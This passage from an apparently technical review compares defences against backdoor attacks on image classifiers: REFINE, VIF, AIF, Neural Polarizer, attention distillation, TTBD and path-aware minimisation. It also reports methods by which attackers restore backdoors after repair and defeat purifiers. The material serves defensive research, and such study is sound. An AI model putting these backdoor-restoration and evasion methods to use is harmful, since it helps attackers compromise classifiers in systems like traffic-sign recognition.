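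REFINE, from Chen and colleagues, borrows from model reprogramming, a technique for using a trained network on a new task without changing its weights. The user trains a transformation of the inputs and decides what each old output class will mean in the new task. In REFINE the new task is the old one with its class names shuffled:

1. The defender draws a random shuffle in which every class changes its meaning, and then keeps it fixed.
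2. The suspect model labels a set of unlabelled images. Its answers serve as pseudo-labels.
3. A U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, transforms each image. The model classifies the result, and the defender translates its answer with the shuffle.
4. Training adjusts only the U-Net, so that the translated answers match the pseudo-labels.

Suppose there are three classes, and the defender reads the model's output "dog" as "cat", "ship" as "dog" and "cat" as "ship". The table gives invented probabilities for a photograph of a cat.

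| Image given to the model | Read as "cat" (model's "dog") | Read as "dog" (model's "ship") | Read as "ship" (model's "cat") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Photograph after the trained U-Net | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The main training loss is −ln p, where p is the translated probability of the pseudo-label, here "cat". It is 3.51 for the unaltered photograph and 0.22 for the transformed one. Copying the input therefore gives a very high loss, although it can keep an ordinary filter's loss low. The U-Net has to turn cat photographs into images that the model labels "dog", though they need not look like dogs. The transformed images that Chen and colleagues show contain nothing a person would recognise.

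A second loss term pulls together the transformed images that share a pseudo-label:

L_sup = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(x̃ᵢ · x̃ₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(x̃ᵢ · x̃ₐ / τ) ]

Here x̃ᵢ is a transformed image. The index p runs over P(i), the set of other images in the batch with the same pseudo-label, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The dot product measures similarity, and τ is a constant. The term falls as images of the same class become more alike and images of different classes become less alike.

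Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Attack success was below 3% in all fourteen cases. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, their figures show a fall for four of the seven attacks, by as much as 4.5 points, although they write that accuracy improved. On CIFAR-10, BATT, an attack whose trigger is a rotation of the image, succeeded at least 98.89% of the time against ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP, but only 1.21% of the time against REFINE.

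They also trained REFINE without the shuffle and without the second loss term. Each cell shows the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, then the attack success rate in per cent. The label-consistent attack poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, and Adaptive-Patch is designed to keep triggered images from forming a separate cluster in the model's features.

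| Attack | Full REFINE | No shuffle | No second loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 70.76 | 2.44 / 1.43 |
| Blended | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 75.30 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| WaNet | 0.64 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 99.53 | 2.01 / 1.45 |
| PhysicalBA | 2.67 / 1.36 | 0.73 / 1.60 | 4.96 / 1.97 |
| BATT | 1.54 / 1.97 | 0.76 / 72.46 | 3.61 / 5.87 |
| Label-consistent | 1.73 / 1.25 | 0.42 / 69.15 | 1.93 / 0.59 |
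| Adaptive-Patch | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 62.94 | 2.48 / 0.32 |

Without the shuffle, six of the seven attacks mostly succeed. A likely reason is that the U-Net's skip connections let triggers through, as they did in the tests by Do and colleagues. Chen and colleagues attribute the defense's failure to the fixed output labels and also support this argument with a theorem. They don't explain why PhysicalBA is an exception.

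However, the shuffle can also lower the attack success rate without removing the trigger. In the three-class example, suppose the attacker's target is "ship" and the trigger on a cat image survives the U-Net. The model outputs "ship", which the defender decodes as "dog". The attack counts as a failure, but the cat is still misclassified. Recovery accuracy would reveal such cases, but Chen and colleagues measure only clean accuracy and attack success. They also plot the model's features for one class under the patch attack, where triggered and benign images fall in the same cluster after transformation. This suggests that the method recovers patched images, but it is weak evidence for the other six attacks.

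#### An attacker who knows about REFINE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker fine-tunes the backdoored model together with a simulated REFINE, using their own shuffle, so that REFINE's loss is already low when the defender starts. On CIFAR-10, attack success with the real REFINE was still only 0.98%. The fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, which might put off a buyer. Chen and colleagues think the attack failed because the defender can choose another shuffle and train a different U-Net.

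The attack doesn't train the model to respond to triggers that have passed through a U-Net, so it is a weaker test than the one that defeated ZIP. But even a stronger attacker would have trouble forcing a particular label without knowing the shuffle. It might be easier to make the model output any wrong label.

#### How much data REFINE needs

REFINE's main drawback is that it needs many unlabelled images from the model's training distribution. In a test with the patch attack, clean accuracy was 91.20% with all of CIFAR-10's training images and 83.93% with a fifth of them. With a tenth, or 5,000 images, it was between 77.9% and 79.9% across four attacks. Attack success stayed below 3% throughout. REFINE also worked fairly well with images of the same ten classes from another collection, CINIC-10, which lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 88.39%. These results assume that the unlabelled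 images carry no triggers, since a triggered image would get the attacker's target as its pseudo-label.

With so much data, the U-Net seems to do part of the classifying itself. Chen and colleagues applied REFINE to vision transformers that classified only 66 to 69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 80%, which a filter that only cleaned images could hardly achieve.

Their test on hosted models supports the same conclusion. Training the U-Net requires gradients, which a hosted model doesn't provide, so they trained a surrogate network to imitate the hosted model's confidence scores on the unlabelled images. They then trained the U-Net using the surrogate and applied it with the hosted model. Attack success was at most 3.72%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.1 points.

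For six of the seven attacks, the surrogate had not learned the backdoor. Its attack success rate was at most 4.30%, and it was 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the hosted model with REFINE. In those cases the defender would have done better to replace the hosted model with the surrogate. For the seventh attack, WaNet, the surrogate copied the backdoor almost perfectly (99.84% attack success rate), and REFINE then disabled it. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether the surrogate has learned the backdoor.

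### Filtering features inside the network

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) filters the features that the network computes from an image rather than the image itself. CLEANN also filtered features, using a dictionary near the output. The neural polarizer is a single linear layer inserted into the suspect model, whose own weights stay fixed.

At each position in an image, a convolutional network has a list of numbers, one per channel. The new layer replaces this list, z, with Wz + b, using the same W and b at every position. In an invented example with two channels, a trigger adds 1 to both, changing a benign position's features from (0.9, 0.3) to (1.9, 1.3). With b = 0, the matrix W with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) maps both versions to (0.3, −0.3), which removes the trigger's effect. It also removes any information about benign images in the sum of the two channels,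 which can lower clean accuracy.

The defender doesn't know which direction to remove and has to estimate it from labelled clean images. Training nests one optimisation inside another, which is why Zhu and colleagues call it bi-level. For each clean image x with true label y:

1. Find y′, the wrong class to which the current network gives the highest probability.
2. Inner problem: find a perturbation δ, within a size limit, that pushes the image as far as possible towards y′.
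3. Outer problem: adjust the new layer to lower

−log p(y | x) − 0.4 log(1 − p(y′ | x + δ)) − 0.4 [log p(y | x + δ) + log(1 − maxₖ p(k | x + δ))]

where k runs over the wrong classes. The first term preserves accuracy on the benign image. The others penalise the layer when the perturbed image gets a wrong label, especially y′.

The perturbation stands in for the unknown trigger, as the generator's synthetic triggers do in adversarial input filtering (AIF). Against an attack with a low-frequency trigger, attack success was 0.21% with perturbations targeted at a particular class and 17.24% with untargeted ones.

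With 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the layer cut average attack success across eight attacks from 95.17% to 1.62%, and average clean accuracy fell from 92.95% to 90.75%. Clean accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 56.47% to 50.54%. Zhu and colleagues do not report recovery accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered images the model then classified correctly.

The layer needs far less data than REFINE, presumably because it has much less to learn. With only 50 labelled images, clean accuracy was still between 86.9% and 89.5% for three attacks. Attack success was 0.20% for patches, 8.97% for Li and colleagues' image-specific noise and 10.83% for the low-frequency trigger. With a hundred times as many images, REFINE had clean accuracy below 80%, although it didn't need labels.

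Zhu and colleagues also found that clean accuracy fell when they moved the filtering layer closer to the input. They explain that small changes in early layers can make the final output unstable, and that benign and triggered features are easier to separate in later layers. By this reasoning, a filter on the image is in the least favourable position because it acts at the input.

They tried one informed attacker, who uses adversarial training to make the backdoored model resistant to small perturbations. Attack success was still at most 5.22% for the four attacks they tested. The attacker didn't train against the inserted layer itself.

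### Using the clean data to repair the model

Model repair usually needs labelled clean images too, but only once, while a filter has to process every input for as long as the model is in use. After repair, benign inputs reach the model unaltered and without extra delay. Guan, Liang and He, in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024), argue that repair is generally more effective because the backdoor is in the model, and that checking or purifying each sample slows the model down.

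Neural attention distillation is a well-known repair method. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images, which should weaken the backdoor. The defender then uses this copy as a teacher, training the original model on the same images to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image the network's activations are strong.

Do and colleagues compared this method with their variational filter (VIF) and AIF. Each cell in the table gives three results on CIFAR-10: the loss of clean accuracy in points, the attack success rate in per cent, and how many points recovery accuracy fell below the model's original clean accuracy.

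| Attack | Attention distillation | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3.81 / 35.71 / 41.68 | 7.70 / 2.52 / 11.27 | 5.60 / 2.37 / 9.03 |
| Noise blend | 2.52 / 1.81 / 28.89 | 6.43 / 1.22 / 7.10 | 4.87 / 1.14 / 6.02 |
| Image blend | 3.87 / 1.63 / 18.92 | 7.53 / 10.52 / 16.50 | 5.23 / 1.96 / 7.10 |
| Input-aware | 2.98 / 1.81 / 4.75 | 7.67 / 3.07 / 12.38 | 5.28 / 5.30 / 11.87 |
| WaNet | 2.95 / 0.93 / 5.42 | 7.97 / 3.96 / 10.67 | 4.30 / 1.22 / 5.67 |

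Distillation lowers clean accuracy less than either filter for all five attacks, and on GTSRB it raises clean accuracy slightly. It also restores labels better than both filters after the input-aware and WaNet attacks. But it leaves more than a third of the patch attacks working, and it recovers far fewer labels from the noise blend even though it stops nearly all of those attacks.

Repair can stop the model from responding to the noise blend, but the noise stays in the image and obscures it. A filter can remove some of the noise before the model classifies the image. The input-aware and WaNet models probably recover well because their attackers had already trained them to correctly classify images with mismatched triggers or random warps. Distillation was also much weaker than the filters against large patches and strong blends.

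Results for distillation differ a good deal between papers. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, distillation cut attack success to 1.96% for a patch but only to 47.64% for a blend, nearly the reverse of the results in the table above. The triggers differed, and Do and colleagues used 7,000 clean images while Zhu and colleagues used 2,500.

#### Repair without a clean set

Guan and colleagues' own method, TTBD, needs no clean set. The defender collects a batch of 100 unlabelled test images, some of which carry triggers, and uses the attacker's inputs to locate the backdoor:

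1. For each image, temporarily remove neurons that it activates strongly, and count how many labels in the whole batch change. A triggered image activates the backdoor's neurons. Removing them changes the labels of the other triggered images as well as some benign ones, so the count tends to be high.
2. Treat the six images with the highest counts as triggered.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the attack on those six images, and how much it contributes to accuracy on the whole batch. The original model's own answers serve as the labels.
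4. Permanently remove the neurons that contribute most to the attack and least to accuracy.

A neuron's contribution is measured using a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change the neuron makes to the attack's success rate when neurons are added in random order. Suppose the attack works 60% of the time with neuron A alone, never with B alone, and always with both. A adds 60 points if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, an average of 80. B adds 0 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 20. Guan and colleagues estimate these averages from about 40 random orders.

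When ten of the 100 images carried triggers, average attack success over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.18% to 2.32%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. With triggers in only 1% of images, a harder case, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and added a second detector. Attack success fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy dropped to 84.50%.

The model remains vulnerable until enough triggered inputs have arrived, which is a serious problem for uses such as a car reading stop signs. The method may also do harm when a batch contains no triggers, because it always picks six images. Guan and colleagues didn't test that case, but when they chose the images at random, clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points and attack success was still 65.23%.

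### Accuracy losses concentrated in a few classes

A small drop in overall clean accuracy after repair can hide large drops in individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured clean accuracy on each class before and after repair. They tested six repair methods on three benchmarks, giving each method 5% of the training set as clean data. For each model, they considered only the repaired versions with an attack success rate of at most 10% and chose the one with the highest overall clean accuracy, as a defender relying on the usual metrics would.

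The table shows some of the worse results. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, I-BAU trains the model to ignore adversarial perturbations, and D3 pushes the weights away from their backdoored values.

| Benchmark and attack | Repair method | Attack success (%) | Change in overall clean accuracy (points) | Loss in the worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
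| CIFAR-10, patch | Attention distillation | 3.76 | −6.71 | 18.00 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | Adversarial neuron pruning | 5.07 | −1.20 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Attention distillation | 0.94 | −8.98 | 30.33 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Adversarial neuron pruning | 5.73 | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, input-aware | I-BAU | 0.85 | +0.69 | 25.19 |

If accuracy on one of 100 equally common classes falls by 52 points and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can offset even that drop.

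A defender can't protect the vulnerable classes in advance, because they vary. In 36 of the 48 combinations of benchmark, attack and repair method, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition, although it was the class that lost 52 points. Different repair methods also damaged different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes of two methods, the median overlap was 0.22, where 1 means identical sets.

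Some of the worst-class loss is noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and the worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. Plain fine-tuning produced worst-class losses of 9 to 14 points on CIFAR-100, and the lower end of that range may mean little, but chance cannot explain a loss of 52 points.

Song and colleagues did not test purifiers. The published clean accuracies of purifiers are also averages over classes, and a filter that blurs fine detail could easily ruin accuracy on two similar traffic signs without affecting the other classes. The results from Song and colleagues are therefore a reason to check accuracy on individual classes under either kind of defence, but they don't by themselves favour purification.

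These results also add to the doubts about attention distillation. It never brought the input-aware attack's success rate below 10% on any of the three benchmarks, whereas Do and colleagues had reduced it to 1.81% on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors that return after repair

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They used less than 1% as many triggered images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% poisoned data.

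Brief training restored the backdoor in models repaired with every standard method tested. Attack success recovered to about 82% on average in models repaired with adversarial neuron pruning, and to about 85% in those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST. The same training did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the repaired models must have retained something of the original backdoor.

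Repair did last when Min and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, but a defender normally has no such images. On one CIFAR-10 network, average attack success was 1.34% after this repair and 2.22% after the extra training.

The weights of the backdoored and repaired models were mixed in different proportions to find out why the other repairs failed. With the usual repairs, more than 20% of attacks succeeded once the backdoored model's share was slightly more than half. With the repair that used real triggers, attack success stayed at 2% or less until that share exceeded 80%. The usual repairs seem to stop as soon as the attack fails on the test images, at weights from which a little training restores the backdoor.

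An attacker usually can't retrain the defender's model, so Min and colleagues trained a generator of small perturbations that imitate the effect of the extra training when added to triggered images. The perturbations raised attack success on repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on models that never had a backdoor. Building the generator requires a retrained copy of the repaired model. Attackers without one could prepare the perturbations on a model repaired by another method, but the average attack success rate was then 32.1%.

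Their proposed remedy, path-aware minimization, uses synthetic triggers reconstructed from the model. Each training step calculates the weight update at a point partway between the current weights and those of the backdoored model, then applies it to the current weights. This moves the repaired model further from the backdoored one. On the same CIFAR-10 network, attack success was 2.24% after repair and 4.55% after the extra training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. The method depends on reconstructing triggers reasonably well. When Chen and colleagues used the same reconstruction technique to train a purifier, a blended attack on ImageNet still succeeded 97.67% of the time.

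Purification leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it doesn't solve the problem of returning backdoors. Anyone who receives the model without its purifier gets a working backdoor. But repair and purification can be combined. In one test by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor left attack success at 91.67%. Adding REFINE to the fine-tuned model reduced attack success to 0.87%, with clean accuracy at 90.42%.

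## Why filtering lowers accuracy on benign inputs

A filter that alters every input lowers accuracy even without an attack. Do and colleagues ran models without backdoors on inputs processed by each of their three filters: input filtering (IF), the variational filter (VIF) and the adversarially trained filter (AIF). The table shows by how many percentage points each one lowered clean accuracy.

| Benchmark | IF | VIF | AIF |
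|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.34 | 7.81 | 4.67 |
| GTSRB | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 2.23 | 3.74 | 4.95 |

On CIFAR-10, VIF lowers the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 7.81 points, about as much as it does for backdoored models. Errors rise from about 5 per 100 images to about 13. On GTSRB, the same method lowers accuracy by only 0.18 points.

When Yu and colleagues tested SampDetox and ShrinkPad, each lowered accuracy on benign GTSRB traffic signs by about 46 points, far more than VIF did. The classifiers differed, but such a large gap is probably mostly due to the purifiers. VIF trains on thousands of labelled signs, and its loss penalises changes that make the model misclassify them, so it can learn which small marks to keep.

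Filtering can lower accuracy on benign inputs for at least four reasons. The filter may remove detail that the classifier needs to identify the class, or it may fail to distinguish triggers from ordinary content. The classifier may perform poorly on filtered images because it wasn't trained on any, or the filter itself may not have been trained enough. All four lead to wrong labels on benign images, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

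### Compression discards class detail

VIF's loss includes an information penalty whose weight, λ₂, sets how heavily the filter compresses each image. Do and colleagues varied λ₂ on a CIFAR-10 model with the input-aware backdoor. When λ₂ was small, the filter kept most of the image and most of the trigger, so clean accuracy and attack success were both high. Heavier compression removes more of the image and the trigger. They chose λ₂ = 0.003, mainly because it gave the best recovery accuracy. A defender cannot choose λ₂ this way, since measuring recovery accuracy requires triggered images, but the same value also worked well on their other benchmarks.

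VIF without the penalty is IF, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the penalty. On the CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, the penalty accounts for 4.47 of the 7.81 points that VIF loses. It accounts for 1.51 points on CelebA and 0.06 on GTSRB. IF has no penalty but still loses 3.34 points on CIFAR-10, and the narrow code in the middle of the autoencoder is a likely cause. When Do and colleagues added skip connections that let the image bypass the code, almost all of the accuracy loss disappeared, but so did the protection.

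Discarding more information does not always remove more of the trigger. On the model with the noise-blend backdoor, the simplest of their four designs lowered clean accuracy by 40.90 percentage points, and 14.52% of attacks succeeded. The design they chose lowered clean accuracy by 6.43 points, and 1.22% of attacks succeeded. Ordinary classification errors don't fully explain the 14.52%. With the simplest design, the model misclassified about 48% of triggered images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 5% of triggered images would have been assigned to the attacker's class.

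The same loss happens step by step when a diffusion model purifies an adversarially perturbed image. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) tracks a classifier's confidence in the true label during this process. The purifier keeps losing information about the class, and after 90 steps confidence in the true label collapses and the classifier favors the attacker's label. The paper calls this "over purification". Guiding the process with the classifier raises confidence in the true label early on and slows the later loss. Backdoor triggers are not adversarial perturbations, but the lost information concerns the picture itself, so losing it would presumably harm a backdoored model's predictions too. This guidance resembles the label term in IF, which also uses the classifier to decide what to keep.

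### Triggers and ordinary content overlap

Chen and colleagues gradually strengthened two purifiers on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor by increasing the padding in ShrinkPad and the share of the image that BDMAE masks. With both methods, attack success and clean accuracy fell together. They also plotted the model's features for images of a single class. Stronger transformations moved the centre of the benign images' features further from its original position.

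The paper attributes the trade-off to overlap between the trigger and the object, since a purifier designed without knowledge of the trigger has to alter the whole image, including the features that identify the object. This is convincing for a blend or a warp, where each pixel carries both image and trigger. It is less convincing for the small patch tested, because anyone who knew where the patch was could remove it and leave nearly all of the object untouched. ShrinkPad harms the object because it resizes and moves the entire image, and BDMAE harms it when it masks the wrong squares. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off for two purifiers that cannot reliably distinguish the trigger from the object, but not that every purifier has this limitation.

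AIF, which is trained on synthetic triggers, is evidence that the trade-off can be improved. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy less than VIF does and defends better against four of the five attacks. On CelebA, however, it lowers clean accuracy more than VIF does.

### The model never trained on filtered images

A model can misclassify a purified image that a person would still recognise, because the model wasn't trained on images like it. Models with the PhysicalBA backdoor are trained on resized images, which seems to be why ShrinkPad reduced the accuracy of one of them so little on CIFAR-10. If ShrinkPad lowers accuracy largely because models aren't used to resized images, other PhysicalBA models should also lose less accuracy than models with other backdoors.

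| Test | ShrinkPad's cost with other backdoors (points) | ShrinkPad's cost with PhysicalBA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues | 28.79 to 30.42 | 3.14 |
| Imagenette, Yu and colleagues | 8.49 to 12.79 | 0.46 |
| GTSRB, Yu and colleagues | 32.23 to 56.47 | 54.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 6.25 to 7.09 | 3.70 |

Within each row, ShrinkPad makes the same change to the same kind of image, so training, rather than information loss, explains why the PhysicalBA models on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette lose so much less accuracy. The PhysicalBA model on GTSRB is an exception, but the attack on it succeeded only 3.04% of the time after ShrinkPad, compared with more than 85% on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The GTSRB model seems not to have learned to handle shrinking at all, for either triggers or signs.

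Chen and colleagues' results on a 50-class subset of ImageNet are less consistent. Accuracy rose by 0.16 points on the PhysicalBA model and fell by 4 to 8 points on five others, but it also rose by 2.64 points on the model with the BATT backdoor, whose trigger is a rotation. That model had trained on some rotated pictures, which may explain the gain, though BATT gave no such advantage on CIFAR-10.

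A defender who cannot retrain the model can instead adapt the filter to it. IF does this through its label term, which the plain autoencoder lacks. Averaged over the five backdoored CIFAR-10 models of Do and colleagues, the autoencoder lowers clean accuracy by 4.53 points and IF lowers it by 3.98. On CelebA, the average drops are 2.52 and 2.86 points, so the label term doesn't help there. It helps substantially only on GTSRB with WaNet, where the autoencoder's blur seems to trigger the backdoor. So for a filter trained on the task's own images, either the model's unfamiliarity with filtered images is usually a minor cause of the accuracy loss, or the label term does little to correct it.

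This problem may be worse for general-purpose diffusion models. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that they are trained only on images, without information about the particular classifier, which may limit how well they purify. It also says that researchers usually tune these purifiers for validation accuracy, which can hide how much they damage the images. The argument is about adversarial attacks, and it doesn't establish how much the mismatch lowers accuracy.

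A more direct test would be to retrain the model on filtered benign images. Retraining would recover the accuracy lost because the model was unfamiliar with filtered images, and any remaining loss would suggest that the filter had removed information the model needed. None of these experiments includes that test, and the defenders who most need a purifier often cannot retrain the model.

### Too little data, or too little training

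Most defenders will have fewer clean images than the 7,000 that Do and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. They repeated their test against the input-aware attack with smaller sets, down to 350 images. In one version, the filter always trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data), so a smaller set also meant fewer training steps. In the other, they added epochs to keep the number of steps the same. Each cell shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, then the attack success rate in per cent.

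| Clean images | VIF, 600 passes | VIF, equal steps | IF, 600 passes | IF, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7.67 / 3.07 | 7.67 / 3.07 | 4.47 / 16.35 | 4.47 / 16.35 |
| 2,800 | 9.83 / 4.30 | 7.87 / 4.26 | 5.37 / 9.48 | 3.83 / 20.22 |
| 1,400 | 12.13 / 3.30 | 8.97 / 3.70 | 7.90 / 6.70 | 4.20 / 18.37 |
| 700 | 17.10 / 2.70 | 9.37 / 3.44 | 11.60 / 4.07 | 4.23 / 26.33 |
| 350 | 27.80 / 5.67 | 11.27 / 4.67 | 25.93 / 6.70 | 4.87 / 21.00 |

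Trained on 350 images for 600 passes, VIF lowers accuracy on benign inputs by 27.80 points, about 20 more than when it is trained on the full set of 7,000. At a batch size of 128, 600 passes take about 33,000 steps with 7,000 images but fewer than 2,000 with 350. When the number of steps is kept equal, the loss with 350 images falls to 11.27 points. More than four-fifths of the extra loss therefore comes from training for too few steps, and only 3.60 points come from having less data. Do and colleagues explain that after so few steps the filter has not yet learned to reconstruct images well.

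In the IF columns, an undertrained filter also blocks more triggers. With 700 images, stopping early lowers benign accuracy by 11.60 points, and 4.07% of attacks still succeed. Training for the full number of steps reduces the loss to 4.23 points, but 26.33% of attacks then succeed. A filter that reconstructs images badly acts much like one that compresses them heavily. VIF has an advantage when data is scarce because its penalty keeps suppressing triggers after reconstruction improves. AIF falls in between, losing 7.83 points and letting through 12.96% of attacks with 350 images and equal steps.

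The same problem may affect REFINE, which also lost clean accuracy as Chen and colleagues reduced the unlabelled data. They normally train for 150 passes over the data. If they did the same with the smaller sets, training on the smallest also took far fewer steps, and longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### What REFINE's theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the trade-off. Their Theorem 1 is

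average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

- x is an image, and x̃ is the same image after purification.
- F(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the K classes. The left side is the average distance that purification moves this list. It can be at most √2, or about 1.41, which happens when the model goes from certainty about one class to certainty about another.
- μ is the distribution of the model's representations f(x), the scores that it converts into probabilities. μ̃ is the same for purified images.
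- W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that points in one distribution would have to move to produce the other.
- α is the largest value of Φ(x̃|x)/Φ(x̃), where Φ is a probability density. It measures how much more likely a particular purified image becomes once the original is known, and it is never below 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that a purifier has to change the representations of triggered images to work. If the representations barely change, the predictions barely change either, and the model still gives the attacker's label. They add that existing purifiers avoid changing the representations to preserve clean accuracy.

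But the theorem doesn't connect triggered images to benign ones. It is consistent with a perfectly selective filter, which would return benign images unchanged and restore triggered ones exactly. Both sides of the inequality would then be 0 for benign images, while the representations and predictions for triggered images would change a lot. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a larger change in the representations allows the predictions to change more but doesn't require it. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee performance on clean samples, so they add a loss term to maintain it.

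The limit is also very loose. Suppose a purifier is deterministic and turns 10,000 equally likely test images into 10,000 different outputs. Knowing the original image then makes its purified version 10,000 times as likely, so α is 10,000. With ten classes, the factor in front of W₁ is about 63,000. The left side cannot exceed 1.41 anyway, so the theorem gives no further information unless W₁ is below about 0.00002.

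A more serious problem is that the inequality can be false. If a purifier swaps two equally likely images, one of a cat and one of a dog, the distributions μ and μ̃ are identical and W₁ is 0, but every prediction changes. The error is in the step of the proof that picks out the classes whose probabilities rise and fall the most. The proof treats these classes as fixed across all pairs of original and purified images, but they depend on the pair. In this example, "dog" rises the most for one pair and "cat" for the other.

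The swap is an extreme case, but REFINE does something similar by turning images of each class into images that the model assigns to another class. The overall distribution of representations could stay much the same while the model's label for every image changed.

A better measure follows each image separately. *Consistency Purification* (2024), which concerns certified defences against adversarial perturbations, defines the "transport" of a purifier as

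T = ∫ ‖x − π(x)‖ p(x) dx

where p is the distribution of images and π(x) is the image after the purifier has added noise and removed it. In words, it is the average distance between an image and its own purified version. For the cat and the dog, transport is large even though W₁ is 0. Applying the same idea to the representations gives a simpler inequality that does hold:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖₂

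It holds because softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, never increases the distance between two lists of scores. It also holds separately for benign and triggered images, so a purifier could in principle change one group and leave the other alone.

Even large changes to benign images need not lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran REFINE on two other CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, with seven backdoors each. With its large clean set, REFINE changed the images beyond recognition, yet clean accuracy rose in all fourteen cases, by 0.45 to 2.15 points.

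### How common attacks must be for filtering to pay

Suppose a filter lowers accuracy on benign inputs by c points and raises it on triggered inputs by g points. If a share π of all inputs carry triggers, filtering improves overall accuracy when πg is greater than (1 − π)c. The break-even share is

π* = c / (c + g)

For VIF against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, c is 7.67. The model labels 82.2% of triggered images correctly after filtering. Without a filter it gets about 10% right, because roughly a tenth of the images already belong to the attacker's target class. So g is about 72.2, and

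π* = 7.67 / (7.67 + 72.2) ≈ 9.6%

Filtering gives the user more correct labels than leaving the backdoored model unprotected only if at least about one input in ten carries a trigger. On GTSRB, where VIF lowers accuracy on benign inputs by only 0.11 points when defending against the same attack, the threshold is about 0.1% of inputs.

The table gives the break-even percentage of triggered inputs for six other purifiers, calculated in the same way from the results of Yu and colleagues.

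| Purifier | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, WaNet | GTSRB, BadNets | GTSRB, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 38.9 | 40.9 | 61.0 | 39.5 |
| BDMAE | 1.8 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| ZIP | 7.5 | 39.4 | 9.3 | 34.0 |
| DataElixir | 6.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| SampDetox | 14.1 | 15.3 | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| SemPurify | 2.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 18.7 |

BDMAE and DataElixir, which purify selectively, do well mainly because c is small. A purifier can have a low break-even share even when it often fails to stop the attack. BDMAE's break-even share against WaNet on CIFAR-10 is only 8.7%, but more than half of those attacks still succeed. If purification lowers accuracy on both benign and triggered images, no share is high enough. This happens when the trigger is a faint cartoon blended into CIFAR-10 images, where BDMAE lowers accuracy by 1.34 points on benign images and from 10.31% to 2.80% on triggered ones.

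#### When a successful attack costs more

Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but letting an intruder through a door is usually worse than turning an employee away. Suppose a successful attack does w times as much harm as an ordinary error. Out of 100 triggered images, the unprotected CIFAR-10 model wrongly assigns the attacker's label to about 90, for a total harm of 90w. With VIF, about 18 labels are wrong, of which roughly 2.8 are successful attacks and 15 are ordinary errors, for a total harm of 2.8w + 15. The gain per 100 triggered inputs is therefore about 87.2w − 15, which replaces g in the formula.

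| Cost of a successful attack, in ordinary errors | Break-even share of triggered inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.09% |

The choice of filter also depends on how harmful an attack is. IF lowers accuracy on benign inputs by 3.20 points less than VIF does, but it stops fewer of these attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, VIF is the better choice only when about a third or more of inputs carry triggers. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as any other error, VIF is better when more than 2.7% of inputs carry triggers.

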